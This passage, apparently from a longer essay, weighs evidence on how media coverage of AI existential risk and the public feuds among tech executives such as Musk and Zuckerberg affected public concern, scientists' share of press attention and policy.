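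Stories about extinction may still be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't easily picture themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works. Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a message can fail to move people without distracting them from anything else.

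Longer exposure to the arguments may matter more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a book talk at Harvard that March. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most. But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and listening to an evening of argument is very different from reading a paragraph about a tweet.

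None of these experiments tested the effect of the speaker's fame, which was what made the executives' disputes distinctive. Researchers could show three groups the same warning, attributed to Musk for one group, to an unknown computer scientist for another and to nobody for the third. In 2017, Musk's name might have made readers take the danger seriously because he built rockets, or dismiss it because he seemed eccentric. An experiment run now could not settle which happened, because Musk has since bought Twitter and become a divisive figure in American politics, so readers would be reacting to a very different reputation.

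### Whether celebrities crowded out everyone else

Many of the researchers who criticised Musk in 2017 believed that his fame did damage. Etzioni told Discover that Musk's "obsession" with an existential threat distracted from the issues of jobs and weapons. Martin Ford, who wrote a book about automation, told the magazine that Musk's fears were legitimate but that the danger was probably 30 to 50 years away or more, and that the fears drew attention from nearer problems such as cybercrime.

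As AI became a bigger story, newspapers cited scientists in a smaller share of articles but in more articles overall. The falling share therefore does not show that famous executives crowded researchers out. Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers cited scientific sources more frequently between 2009 and 2012 than later. But their sample contains only about 25 articles from those four years, and 116 articles in the whole sample cite a scientist, so at least 91 of those must date from 2013 or later. More readers probably came across scientists in AI coverage after 2012 than before.

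The press gave little attention to AI's present harms, but the executives' quarrels are unlikely to be the main cause. British newspapers gave far more space to product announcements than to Musk, and could have covered biased algorithms by running fewer stories about products such as running shoes. In the study by Zai and colleagues, ethics and morality was the least used of the six frames, even though none of the executives' big public clashes over AI took place in the two years it covered.

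The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi weaken the complaint further, at least as a claim about readers, but they don't show how editors, officials and funders use limited time and money. Editors' choices also affect readers, who can keep worrying about a harm they already know about but not about one that no newspaper has investigated. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, distinguishes the effect on readers from the effect on institutions, and treats the latter as an open question.

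One defence of the coverage is that Musk reached people whom researchers could not. He had 10.6 million Twitter followers in July 2017, and few readers of a business website would have opened an article about how to specify a machine's goals. Metz's 2018 article for The New York Times used interest in the feud to show readers what the experts disagreed about. It appeared in print as "Moguls and Killer Robots" and began with the dinner at Zuckerberg's house, but it also covered AlphaGo, the boat-racing program and the objections of Brooks and Etzioni.

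The executives' characters were also newsworthy. If a few people may end up controlling a very powerful technology, the public has good reason to ask whether they keep promises, accept limits and listen to criticism. Most of the personal details in the July 2017 reports, such as Zuckerberg's brisket and Musk's put-down, revealed little about how either man would use power. Musk's demand for control of OpenAI would have been much more informative, but it was still private.

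Nobody has established whether the publicity changed what governments did. Governor Hickenlooper's response to Musk's 2017 speech suggests that a famous speaker can get a politician's attention. To show an effect on policy, someone would have to trace a law, a budget or an inquiry back to the warnings and rule out other causes, including progress in AI.
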